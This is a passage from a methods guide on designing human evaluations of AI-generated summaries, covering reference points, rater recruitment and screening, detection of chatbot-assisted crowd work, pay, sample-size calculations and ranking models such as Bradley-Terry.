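These systems date from 2019 to 2022, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the four-way comparison with current models. Some newer work automates the method. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025), for example, uses a model trained to estimate how many content units two summaries share. Newer human studies have let raters decide for themselves what is important, with mixed results. In *References Matter*, human summaries averaged 4.22 for relevance and Claude 3.5's averaged 4.26, while the raters of Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found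 human summaries more informative than the models'. Neither study had workers judge the summaries without the source, so prior taste could have affected both. Adding a group that doesn't see the source takes little extra work. If its ranking matches that of the raters who read the source, there is little evidence that reading it made a difference.

### One writer's selection

Content units share a weakness with word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, because both reward agreement with whoever wrote the reference. In an example from Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, a three-sentence reference about a football match yields nine units. Three of them cover only the facts that one player is Brazilian and that the other is a goalkeeper and plays for Arsenal. Two more, that the goalkeeper "clashed with" and "clattered" his opponent, describe the same collision. BRIO's summary conveyed seven of the nine units,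 and GPT-3's conveyed three. GPT-3's summary also reported a possible concussion, but it received no credit for this because the reference didn't mention it. Workers who had read the article preferred GPT-3's summary, scoring it 4.00 against 3.33 for BRIO's.

Using several references reduces dependence on one writer. Zeldes and colleagues had five summaries for each of 32 texts. A single summary typically reflected about a tenth of a text's clauses, but all five together reflected about 28%. Of the clauses mentioned in any summary, the largest group appeared in just one. A list of points from one reference would therefore include many that other writers leave out and miss many that they include.

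Weights reduce the influence of these individual choices, since a fact that one writer in five mentions counts a fifth as much as one that all five mention. But how often writers mention a fact is only a rough guide to its importance. If only one of five summaries of a drug trial reports a rare, fatal side effect, the Pyramid method gives that fact the lowest weight.

Another response is to replace poor references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses summaries written by language models as references, citing a study in which people preferred such summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. This may improve the prose, but the model's choice of content then becomes the standard, which favors systems that choose similar content. *References Matter* also found that model summaries vary less than human ones, so adding more of them brings in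 fewer new points.

A list of required points can avoid the problem if it is written for a stated reader. Dai and colleagues note that a summary of a medical consultation must meet different standards for the doctor and the patient. General-purpose scores are a poor substitute for asking the readers themselves. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) compared automatic scores with individual readers' judgements of how well summaries met their needs, and the best chance-corrected agreement was only 0.17. Model judges given a profile of the reader did no better than automatic scores that use no reference.

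To write such a list, the designer can ask two or three intended readers, or people who know their work, to each note what they would need from the source text. They do this before seeing any output, because a list drawn from outputs favours the systems that produced them. Points that everyone names are required, and the rest are optional or need discussion. Past summaries written for the same readers can suggest points they forgot. Nenkova and colleagues make a related criticism of question-answering evaluations whose lists came mostly from systems' answers, arguing that inclusion by a system is no evidence that a point is important.

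Even a good list can omit important content, so raters should be able to record anything important that is missing from the list. The designer can then add it and recheck every output for that item. The final list might have five required points and four optional ones. The report can then give the share of required points that each system conveys and, separately, how often an output conveys all five.

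## Choosing, screening and training the raters

The choice of raters, like a list of required points, has to suit a stated reader. A hospital that wants to know which of two systems writes leaflets that patients prefer should ask patients, but it needs doctors to judge whether the leaflets contain dangerous mistakes. One study can use both groups, with each judging what it knows.

| Raters | Relevance | Fluency | Factual accuracy | Coverage |
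|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Good on everyday topics | Good in their first language | Miss subtle errors without training and help | Need a list of points |
| Trained staff | Follow the written definition | Good and consistent | Good against the source text | Good with a list |
| Subject experts | Good for specialist readers | May accept jargon that others can't follow | Can spot errors that the source text doesn't reveal | Can write the list |
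| Intended users | Know what they need | Good | Limited to what they can look up | May not notice a gap |
| The researchers | Know the definitions best | Good | Good against the source text | Good with a list |

The researchers themselves are patient and cost nothing extra, but they hope for a particular result and may recognize their own system's outputs. They are more useful for running the pilot and preparing practice items than for judging which system is better.

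"Expert" can also mean several things. *SummEval* used experts who had written about summarization, but that doesn't qualify anyone to check a medical claim. In Hwang and colleagues' study of research reports, near and deep experts judged differently even within one subject.

### Crowd workers and experts on the same summaries

For *SummEval*, Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores of five crowd workers and of three experts for each summary. The two sets of averages had a correlation close to 0, even though each worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more. One human-written reference summary, about a footballer, ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". It scored 2.3 for relevance from the experts and 4.4 from the workers.

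Random noise is unlikely to explain why the workers' ratings differed from the experts'. Agreement among the workers was 0.49, so an average over five of them should be fairly stable, with a reliability of about 0.83. The workers seem to have consistently judged something different from what the experts judged.

Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021), in *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, found much closer agreement. They used summaries of German posts from a telephone company's customer forum. Two master's students in linguistics served as experts, and each of the 50 summaries also got ratings from 24 crowd workers and 24 people in a laboratory. Correlations between the crowd and the experts ranged from moderate to very strong across nine criteria. Correlations between the crowd and the laboratory group were even stronger on almost every criterion, so working unsupervised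 at home did little harm to the quality of the ratings.

Several features of the design made agreement easier. The crowd workers had passed a language test and a practice task, and 24 ratings give a steadier result than five. The team had also used earlier crowd ratings to pick the 50 summaries so that they ranged from very bad to very good. People can agree more easily on how to rank such a range than on how to rank the *SummEval* summaries, many of which the experts considered almost flawless in consistency and fluency.

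The results became erratic with fewer workers. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly drew three of the 24 workers at random and compared their scores with those of an earlier group of three. The correlation varied between 0.2 and 0.75. The scores of two random groups of 12 correlated at about 0.8 or more on eight of the nine criteria. The team recommends around ten crowd workers per summary.

The experts also had trouble. They first rated the summaries alone, then met to discuss every disagreement. The table shows their chance-corrected agreement on the 50 summaries that crowd workers had assembled from sentences in the posts and on 27 that a simple program, TextRank, had extracted.

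| Criterion | Crowd-made, before meeting | After | TextRank, before meeting | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.04 | 0.72 |
| Grammaticality | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Informativeness | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Iskender and colleagues conclude that expert evaluations need such meetings. But as in the second round for *SummEval*, discussion can bring scores closer together without making them correct, so a report should also give the agreement from before the meeting.

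### Texts that divide experts

Even subject experts disagree about some texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models answer yes-or-no questions about political texts, such as whether a passage concerns fiscal policy. For two of the 14 tasks, five subject experts each judged the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% of the time on the second ten, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

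This is a small sample, and classifying political texts differs from judging summaries, but the drop suggests that some items are hard for everyone and that hiring better-qualified raters won't resolve them. Better instructions sometimes resolve such items. When Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases on one task, agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Familiarity may have helped, since they were labelling the same texts a second time, but most of the recent language models also agreed more with the researchers under the new rules.

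A designer can have several models judge the pilot items and then have people discuss the ones on which the models disagree, since those are likely to expose gaps in the instructions. The main study should still draw its items at random, because a set chosen for difficulty would understate how well raters agree.

### How the rater pool changes the winner

Even careful raters with clear instructions can prefer different systems because they are different people. The largest test of this is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, March 2026), in which 23,404 people compared 28 chatbots using a framework called HUMAINE. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies. The study covers conversations, not summaries.

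The team recruited participants from 22 demographic groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then picked the better chatbot or declared a tie, once overall and once on each of four criteria.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but the order below it depended on which raters were asked. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. For comparison, two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same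 age groups.

Some of this movement is chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should affect all three groupings about equally, so the larger shift for age is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because participants picked their own topics. If older people asked about different things than younger people did, the models may have changed rank because of the questions. A difference between age groups would be easier to interpret in a summary evaluation, where everyone reads the same articles.

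The share of ties varied even more than the ranks. Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on "trust, ethics and safety", compared with 10% when choosing the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary chats give people little basis for judging safety. Changing the raters would not fix the second problem, because an evaluation needs some items that test each criterion that matters.

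#### Weighting to a population

A study's raters rarely match its intended readers. Weighting corrects for this by counting each group in proportion to its share of the readers. Suppose half the raters are under 35, but only a quarter of the readers are. System A wins 60% of comparisons among the younger raters and 44% among the older ones. Its overall win rate is 52% if the two groups count equally, but 48% after weighting.

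- Unweighted: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 44 = 52%, so A wins.
- Weighted: 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 44 = 48%, so A loses.

Petrova and colleagues did the same with a statistical model. They estimated how far each group's preferences departed from the average, then combined the groups in their census proportions. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so in the example 100 weighted raters give about as much precision as 80 unweighted ones.

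Weighting corrects only for the characteristics the designer measured. HUMAINE did not adjust for education or income. Its participants had also all signed up to Prolific, and a 60-year-old who does online studies for money may not think like other 60-year-olds.

A weighted average can also hide the fact that the winning model serves one group badly. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided votes from the chatbot site LMArena into four groups by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strongest on average but did clearly worse for some languages. A mixture of four models, each used for a share of requests, gave the worst-served group a better result. Few publishers would run four systems at once, but any study can report the winner for each main group of readers alongside the overall winner.

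### Screening 200 workers down to 12

Once the designer knows whom to recruit, a screening procedure has to find those who can do the work. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, documented one for summary evaluation on Mechanical Turk:

1. *Platform filters.* Workers had to be in the United States, with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The team admitted 200.
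2. *Training.* They read definitions of six criteria with good and bad examples, then explained the task in their own words.
3. *Qualification test.* They read three articles and answered yes or no on each criterion for one summary of each. A highlighted instruction in the last part told them to ignore the task and select certain answers. This attention check eliminated 62 people. Of the rest, 8 made no mistakes and 18 made one, and these 26 went on.
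4. *Endurance test.* Over about an hour, they scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important content. Nineteen people started and 12 finished.
5. *Trial of the real task.* The 12 compared summaries with a reference, scoring how much of the content of each appeared in the other. Eight finished all 30 sets within a week.

The trial shows what screening achieved. The team gave the same task to other groups and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

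| Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 276 workers with platform filters only | 0.08 |
| The most consistent 19% of those workers, selected afterwards by a statistical method | 0.38 |
| 8 workers from CloudResearch, a service that vets workers | 0.51 |
| 8 workers who passed the screening | 0.53 |

Platform filters alone were almost useless. Selecting good workers afterwards helped, but it meant discarding most of the answers, which left an average of 2.4 workers per item.

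A weakness of the endurance test was that anyone who finished it passed. One of the 12 workers usually submitted answers faster than the team thought anyone could read the article, and removing that worker raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.45. However, the team assumed a reading speed of 130 words a minute, which is closer to the speed of speech. Most adults read silently much faster, so a designer should base the minimum time on how long careful readers take in the pilot.

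#### Cost, and what agreement doesn't prove

The screening cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. That figure depends on very low pay. The qualification test paid $1 for what was evidently half an hour's work, or $2 an hour by the team's own calculation, and most people who took it earned nothing more. At $15 an hour, the wages for this stage would have been $1,500 instead of $200.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that raters who agree with each other may still be wrong. They compared the screened workers' answers to 50 questions with experts' answers and found a correlation of 0.03. The uncertainty range, −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide to tell whether the workers were good or bad judges. GPT-4, a language model, reached a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same questions. A screening procedure should therefore end with a check against provable answers, such as a set of planted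 factual errors.

Screening can raise agreement between raters without making them more careful, because it can select people who share a taste. Suppose 60% of readers prefer short summaries, 40% prefer full ones, and the researchers who write the screening test's answer key prefer short ones. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second pass the test, people who prefer short summaries make up 86% of the final pool. The chance that two randomly drawn raters share a preference rises from 52% to 76%, so the study appears more reliable even though its raters represent readers less well.

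A screening test is most likely to select raters for their taste when it covers relevance or overall preference. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues required candidates to give scores close to an expert's on every criterion, which may have selected for the expert's taste as well as for care. It is safer to screen on questions with a demonstrable answer, such as whether the source text supports a statement, and to leave questions of taste out of the pass mark. Comparing the age, background and preferences of those who passed and those who failed will show whether the test has removed one kind of reader.

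### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can pass every screening test and then have a language model do the ratings. The study would partly measure the model's preferences, and if its purpose was to check a model judge against people, the check would be circular.

Estimates of how often online workers use AI to complete their tasks differ widely, partly because they count different things. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The team had no data on other chatbots, so the true figure for these workers may be higher.

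Three details matter for preference studies:

- About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, so the problem isn't limited to written replies.
- Help was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, which describes most summary evaluations.
- Just 5% of the workers produced 64% of the affected submissions. One such person in a pool of 12 could supply a large part of the data.

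The share of participants who appear to use AI depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in summer 2025 and looked for people who had copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and these signs are not proof, but no plausible error would close that gap. The 2026 comparison of platforms covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* counted only answers that chatbots appeared to have completed, and still put Mechanical Turk at 16%. Much of the evidence on crowd workers in earlier sections comes from Mechanical Turk before chatbots were common, so a new study there could get much worse results.

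#### Countermeasures

Researchers often rely on weak signs to detect machine-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 had noticed machine-written ones. Most of the 44 had looked for a typical AI style or unusually fast work. But the people Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower than the others, with a median time of 607 seconds against 372.

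- *Asking people not to use AI* costs nothing. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked, against 4 of 50 without the request. Chance could explain so small a difference.
- *Blocking copy and paste* had mixed results on Mechanical Turk. Signs of AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.
- *Comprehension questions* still help, although a chatbot can answer them. Only 67% of the flagged participants chose the right answer, against 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.
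- *Recording behaviour* is more informative. In a rating task, a worker who copies the whole article has probably pasted it somewhere. Switching to another window is weak evidence on its own, since an honest rater may be looking up a fact.

When cheating is rare, many of an automatic detector's alarms can be false. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports a false-alarm rate of 0.6% for the company's own detector and says that 98.7% of its alarms were right. But if only 10 of 1,000 answers are machine-made, a detector with that false-alarm rate will flag about 6 of the 990 honest answers. Even if it catches all 10 machine-made ones, only 63% of its alarms will be right. Researchers should therefore look more closely at flagged answers rather than reject them automatically. Prolific's detector also examines only open-ended answers, so it cannot catch machine-made ratings.

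Programs that complete a whole study unaided are harder to catch. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than guessing when an AI agent imitated a consistent person throughout, though the agent's behaviour still left traces.

Because a few raters produce most of the unreliable ratings, limiting how many items each person may judge helps more than any single check. For a small study, using known raters in a supervised session avoids most unreliable ratings.

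### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters judge the same few practice items alone, then compare their answers and discuss where they differ. The designer adds each decision to the written instructions so that raters who join later follow the same rules. A second round with new items tests whether the rules work. In a long study, giving all raters a few of the same items every week shows whether their judgments have diverged since the session.

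Calibration is suitable for criteria with definitions, such as faithfulness or coverage, but not for overall preference, because persuading raters to set aside their own taste removes what the study is meant to measure. Raters who judge both should give their overall preferences before the calibration session.

### Attention checks and exclusion rules

The designer should set the rater checks and the exclusion rule before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to dismiss raters as careless for not preferring their favored system. The designer can also report which system wins with and without the excluded raters.

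Strict screening rules remove good raters as well as bad ones. Suppose raters face five checks with two possible answers each. A careful rater passes each check 95% of the time, and a careless rater guesses.

| Rule | Careful raters excluded | Guessers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all five | 23% | 3% |
| Pass at least four | 2% | 19% |

More answer options would improve both rules by making guesses less likely to succeed. With five options, fewer than 1% of guessers would get four or more checks right. If many raters fail, the checks or the instructions may be at fault. Three quarters failed when Schmidtová and colleagues asked workers to mark errors in hotel advertisements.

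Warning raters during the work loses fewer of them than excluding them at the end. In HUMAINE, a language model checked for one-word or repetitive messages and sent participants warnings with advice on how to improve. Participants who received three warnings were removed, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample.

### Pay and workload

HUMAINE paid raters £9 an hour and *SummEval* about $12, while Iskender and colleagues paid laboratory participants €15 and experts €30. Most platforms pay per item, so the designer has to estimate how long an item takes in order to set the price. That estimate should be based on how long careful raters took in the pilot. If they need nine minutes to read and rate an article with five summaries, and the target is $15 an hour, each item should pay $2.25. If the designer instead guesses five minutes and pays $1.25, careful raters will earn $8.33 an hour, and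 raters could reach $15 only by skipping about half the reading.

Screening and training are work, so people who make an honest attempt should be paid for them even if they fail. Researchers can exclude a rater's answers from the analysis and still pay the rater, which also makes raters more willing to admit that they used a chatbot.

Workload also needs a limit. Nakamura and colleagues gave each crowd worker only 20 texts to avoid fatigue. In Zhang and colleagues' one-hour endurance test, 7 of the 19 people who started gave up. The pilot can show when rating quality begins to fall, for example if an early item is repeated near the end. Shuffling the order of items for each rater keeps tiredness from always affecting the same items.

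## Deciding how many judgements are needed and who won

Any study judges only a small share of the texts its systems will handle, so the result depends partly on which texts happen to be chosen. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. In the same way, a win rate on 100 articles is an estimate of the win rate on all such articles. Statistics can show how far off that estimate might be by chance, but they can't correct for choosing the wrong kind of articles.

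### Choosing the source texts

A company that wants summaries of customer complaints should test systems on complaints, not on news articles. The designer should draw a random sample of recent complaints, because people who pick examples by hand tend to choose short, tidy ones. The designer should also remove duplicates and any text that the developers used to build or tune a system. Each system then writes one output per source text, with the settings its users will have, because choosing the best of several attempts would overstate the quality of a system whose users see only the first.

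A random sample contains few examples of rare kinds of text. If 10% of complaints run to several pages, a random sample of 100 contains about ten of them. The designer can instead draw 50 long complaints and 50 short ones, then weight the results by the real proportions, as with groups of raters.

A narrower set of source texts can give a clearer result from the same number of judgements. Lee compared the open-ended prompts of Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks, for pairs of models that appear in both. Win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in the Arena as in MT-Bench. Part of this difference may come from the calculation, because Arena prompts rarely repeat and the "win rate" for one prompt is usually based on a single vote. However, a result from a fixed set of tasks applies only to similar tasks.

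### How many items for two systems

Take the simplest case, in which one rater compares two outputs for each source text and there are no ties. The test asks whether the winner's share differs from 50%. Two error rates determine the sample size. A 5% two-sided test wrongly declares a winner in 5% of studies when the systems are equal. *Power* is the share of studies that detect a real difference, and 80% is a common target. If p is the true win rate, the number of items needed is about

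n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For a true win rate of 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.1², or about 194 items.

| True win rate | Items for 80% power | Items for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |

Halving a win rate's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, needed about 114 observations to detect a win rate of 65% with 90% power.

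Ties increase the number of items needed, because the table counts only comparisons with a winner. At the tie rates that Petrova and colleagues found for chatbots, getting 194 comparisons with a winner requires about 216 items for the overall choice (10% ties) and about 554 for trust and safety (65% ties).

### Why some studies need fewer than 100 items

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, seem to contradict the table. They had freelancers rank summaries written by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three news collections. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 25 and of 50 articles from each set of 100. Every sample of 50 gave the same winners as the full set, so they concluded that 50 articles are enough.

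This is plausible for most of their comparisons. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 won 79% of the time against each of the other two models, and detecting a true win rate of 79% takes only about 21 items. StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46%, a difference that would take about 1,220 items to detect. With 100 articles, the 95% confidence interval around 54% runs from 44% to 64%, so the full set doesn't establish which of those two models is better, and samples that agree with it may only be matching a chance result.

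The reported stability of that close pair is also hard to explain. If one system wins on 54 of 100 articles, the other should win in roughly a fifth of random samples of 50, yet Shaib and colleagues report no such samples. In one of the GPT-4 comparisons, the highest win rate in any sample of 50 was 75%, although random samples should scatter around the full set's 79%. Shaib and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

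The results also varied with the question asked, and more articles would not have removed that variation. When the freelancers imagined monitoring the news for important world events, FlanT5 beat StableLM with 53%. When asked which summary best captured the main details, they preferred StableLM to GPT-4, reversing their overall choice. The sample therefore has to be large enough for each question the study is meant to answer.

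### How close the systems are likely to be

Lee examined the 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. The median pair had a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes would be enough to detect with 90% power. Six pairs (17.6%) had win rates within ten points of 50%, and the typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes. A comparison between a new version of a system and the previous one is likely to be this close.

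Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements to estimate the win rate, which then goes into the formula. In the paper's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the study would need about 731 judgements. The weakness of this method is that the pilot estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, about 66 judgements would be enough, and if it were 42%, the other system would be better.

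A safer approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the company would switch systems only for a win rate of at least 60%, it needs about 194 items, whatever the win rate in the pilot. The pilot can still show how often raters choose a tie and how long each judgement takes.

Lee stresses that a result without a significant winner doesn't show that the systems are equal. A 50-50 split on 100 items is compatible with true win rates from 40% to 60%. To demonstrate equality, the designer has to set limits beforehand, for example that a win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equal in practice. If the two systems are equal, a study needs about 860 items for an 80% chance of showing that the win rate lies within those limits. Demonstrating that two systems are nearly equal takes about as many items as detecting a small difference between them.

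### Three raters are not three items

Suppose three raters compare the same two summaries, and one summary leaves out the main event. All three will probably pick the other. Their votes give good evidence about this article, but the second and third votes add little about how the systems do on other articles. A study with 100 items and three raters therefore has 300 judgements but less information than 300 separate items would give. For n items with m raters each, the *effective sample size* is

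nm / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two raters' judgements of the same item. With 100 items, three raters and r = 0.4, it is 300 / 1.8, or about 167. Inter-rater agreement, corrected for chance, is a reasonable estimate of r. The more closely raters agree, the less each additional rater contributes.

The same 300 judgements are worth different amounts in different designs:

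| Items | Raters per item | Effective size at r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 150 | 2 | 214 |
| 100 | 3 | 167 |
| 30 | 10 | 65 |

With 100 items and a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of raters could not raise the effective size above 100 / 0.4 = 250. At the same correlation, the study by Soetedjo and colleagues, which had 50 articles and three raters, would have an effective size of about 83, enough to detect a win rate of about 65% between two of its systems.

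Experiments support one rater per item when the goal is to rank systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 13 systems for one language pair and 15 for another. Three translators judged each document. They then simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing subsets of the judgements, and measured how often a repeated study would put systems in the same order wherever the original had found a significant difference. Rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

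The simulations also showed that one person should judge all the outputs for each source text. This roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with assigning outputs to raters at random. It stops a lenient rater from raising the score of whichever system that person saw most. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, so the findings may not hold for crowd workers. However, Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion about ratings per item with crowd workers.

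*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to give the opposite advice, but it addresses a different problem, which is how to tell which of two models better predicts people's ratings of texts, such as how toxic a comment is. In its simulations, the best use of a fixed budget was sometimes to collect as many as 100 ratings per item. The models in that setting have to predict the spread of opinion on each item, which a few ratings describe poorly. In a preference study, the ratings serve only to compare the systems.

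More raters per item are worthwhile when the study has to identify the best output for a particular source text, when it will test an automatic score on single outputs, or when each item is expensive to prepare, for instance because experts have to write a list of required points. Even a study with one rater per item should have a second person judge some items, perhaps a fifth, so that it can measure agreement.

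### Analysing repeated judgements

An ordinary significance test treats every judgement as independent. If several judgements concern the same item, or come from the same person, the test underestimates the uncertainty. In simulations by Steen and Markert, ordinary tests found a difference between equal systems in about 40% of studies in which the same three people judged everything.

One remedy is to resample whole items, a form of the *bootstrap*:

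1. From the 100 items, draw 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgements of each item that you draw, and calculate the win rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Resampling whole items keeps each item's judgements together, so three raters who agree no longer count as three separate pieces of evidence. Larger groups should also stay together. If ten source texts are chapters of the same book, for example, the designer should resample books. In an automatic reading test of language models with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one from the usual formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by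 Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Resampling items alone ignores differences between raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by comparing two simulated models, one slightly worse than the other, on 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, resampling ratings separately within each item gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy. Resampling raters, with each person's ratings kept together, raised it to 0.045. On social media comments that raters had judged in batches, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for the same measure from 500 to 2,500.

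The other remedy is a statistical model with separate terms for items and raters. For pairwise comparisons it can take this form:

log(chance that A wins / chance that B wins) = b + u + w

Here b is A's average advantage, u is the shift for the item, and w is the shift for the rater. This *mixed-effects model* treats the study's items and raters as random draws from larger groups, so the uncertainty in b includes the chance that other items or raters would have given a different result.

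Neither remedy works well with very few raters. Drawing three people from three with replacement gives only ten possible combinations, and three people are too few for a model to estimate how much raters in general differ. Steen and Markert found that power dropped sharply when only a few people judged all the summaries. Dividing the same work among 20 people makes the result more precise and easier to generalize.

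Studies that collect ratings should subtract the two systems' scores on each item before averaging. This removes the variation that arises because some items are hard for every system. If the systems' scores correlate at 0.5 and vary equally, the subtraction halves the variance of the difference. Miller's formula gives this figure, though the worked example beside it gives a third. Pairwise comparisons already have this advantage.

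### Who won a best-of-three study

Suppose three systems each summarize 100 articles, and a panel of raters picks the best summary of each article. The majority decides, and an extra rater settles it when everyone picks a different summary. Each article then contributes one pick, so the counts need no correction for repeated judgements. System A gets 45 picks, B gets 30 and C gets 25.

If the systems were equally good, each would win about a third of the articles, not half. The *chi-square test* compares the counts with that expectation of 33.3:

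(45 − 33.3)² / 33.3 + (30 − 33.3)² / 33.3 + (25 − 33.3)² / 33.3 = 6.5

If the three systems were equal, a value this large or larger would occur about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The picks are therefore evidence that the systems differ.

That doesn't make A the winner, because the test shows only that the shares differ somewhere. A's closest rival is B, and A won 45 of the 75 articles that either of them won. Under a *sign test*, if A and B were equally likely to win each of those articles, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. A's lead is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 32. The three systems are therefore unlikely to be equal, but the study hasn't shown that A beats B.

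A larger study could show whether A is preferred to B. A won 60% of the picks that went to either A or B. If that is the true rate, detecting the preference with 80% power takes 194 picks of this kind. Three quarters of the articles produced such a pick, so the study would need about 259 articles.

A common shortcut is to decide who won from a confidence interval around one system's share of the picks. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does this in its human study, where the new method received 39.1% of 107 picks, with a 95% interval from 29.9% to 48.3%. The calculation counts a pick for any other system as a failure, and the paper concludes that its win rates are statistically distinct from the baselines. Such an interval can show that the new method did better than a fixed share, such as chance, but not that it beat the runner-up, whose share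 is also uncertain. If the new method had 42 picks and the runner-up had 32, for example, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.3.

### Turning choices into strengths

With many systems, raters may never see some pairs together. The *Bradley-Terry model* estimates a strength s for every system from the comparisons that did take place. It uses the formula that Hu and colleagues applied to features of summaries, so system i beats system j with probability

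s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 6 and 4, the model predicts that A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 9/13, or 69%, even if nobody has compared A with C. The designer should check any direct comparisons against these predictions. If C beats A, a single scale of strength doesn't describe these systems.

Bootstrap intervals around the systems' estimated strengths show which positions in a ranking are secure. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared speech systems for Indian languages, about 200 raters nearly reproduced the full study's ranking of five systems, and about 100 did so for seven systems. The intervals were still wide with these smaller samples, so a ranking can look settled before there is strong evidence that each system is better than the one below it. But requiring two systems' 95% intervals not to overlap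 is too strict. If the intervals are independent and equally wide, this corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.006, rather than the usual 0.05.

The model extends to best-of-several choices. The probability that raters pick system i is its strength divided by the total strength of all the systems on the screen:

s_i / (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k)

In the example with 45, 30 and 25 picks, the counts can serve as the strengths. The model predicts that A would beat B in 45/75, or 60%, of direct comparisons. This assumes that the ratio of A's picks to B's stays the same whichever other texts are shown.

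Vote splitting violates that assumption. In the earlier example, a near-copy of B left A with 40 picks and each version of B with 30. The model would predict that A beats B 57% of the time (40/70), but the true figure is 40%. You can't detect this error from the picks alone, but you could by having raters compare the two leading systems directly on a subset of the items.

### Ties in the model

Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model treats a tie as a third outcome. The probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to

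exp(h), v and exp(−h)

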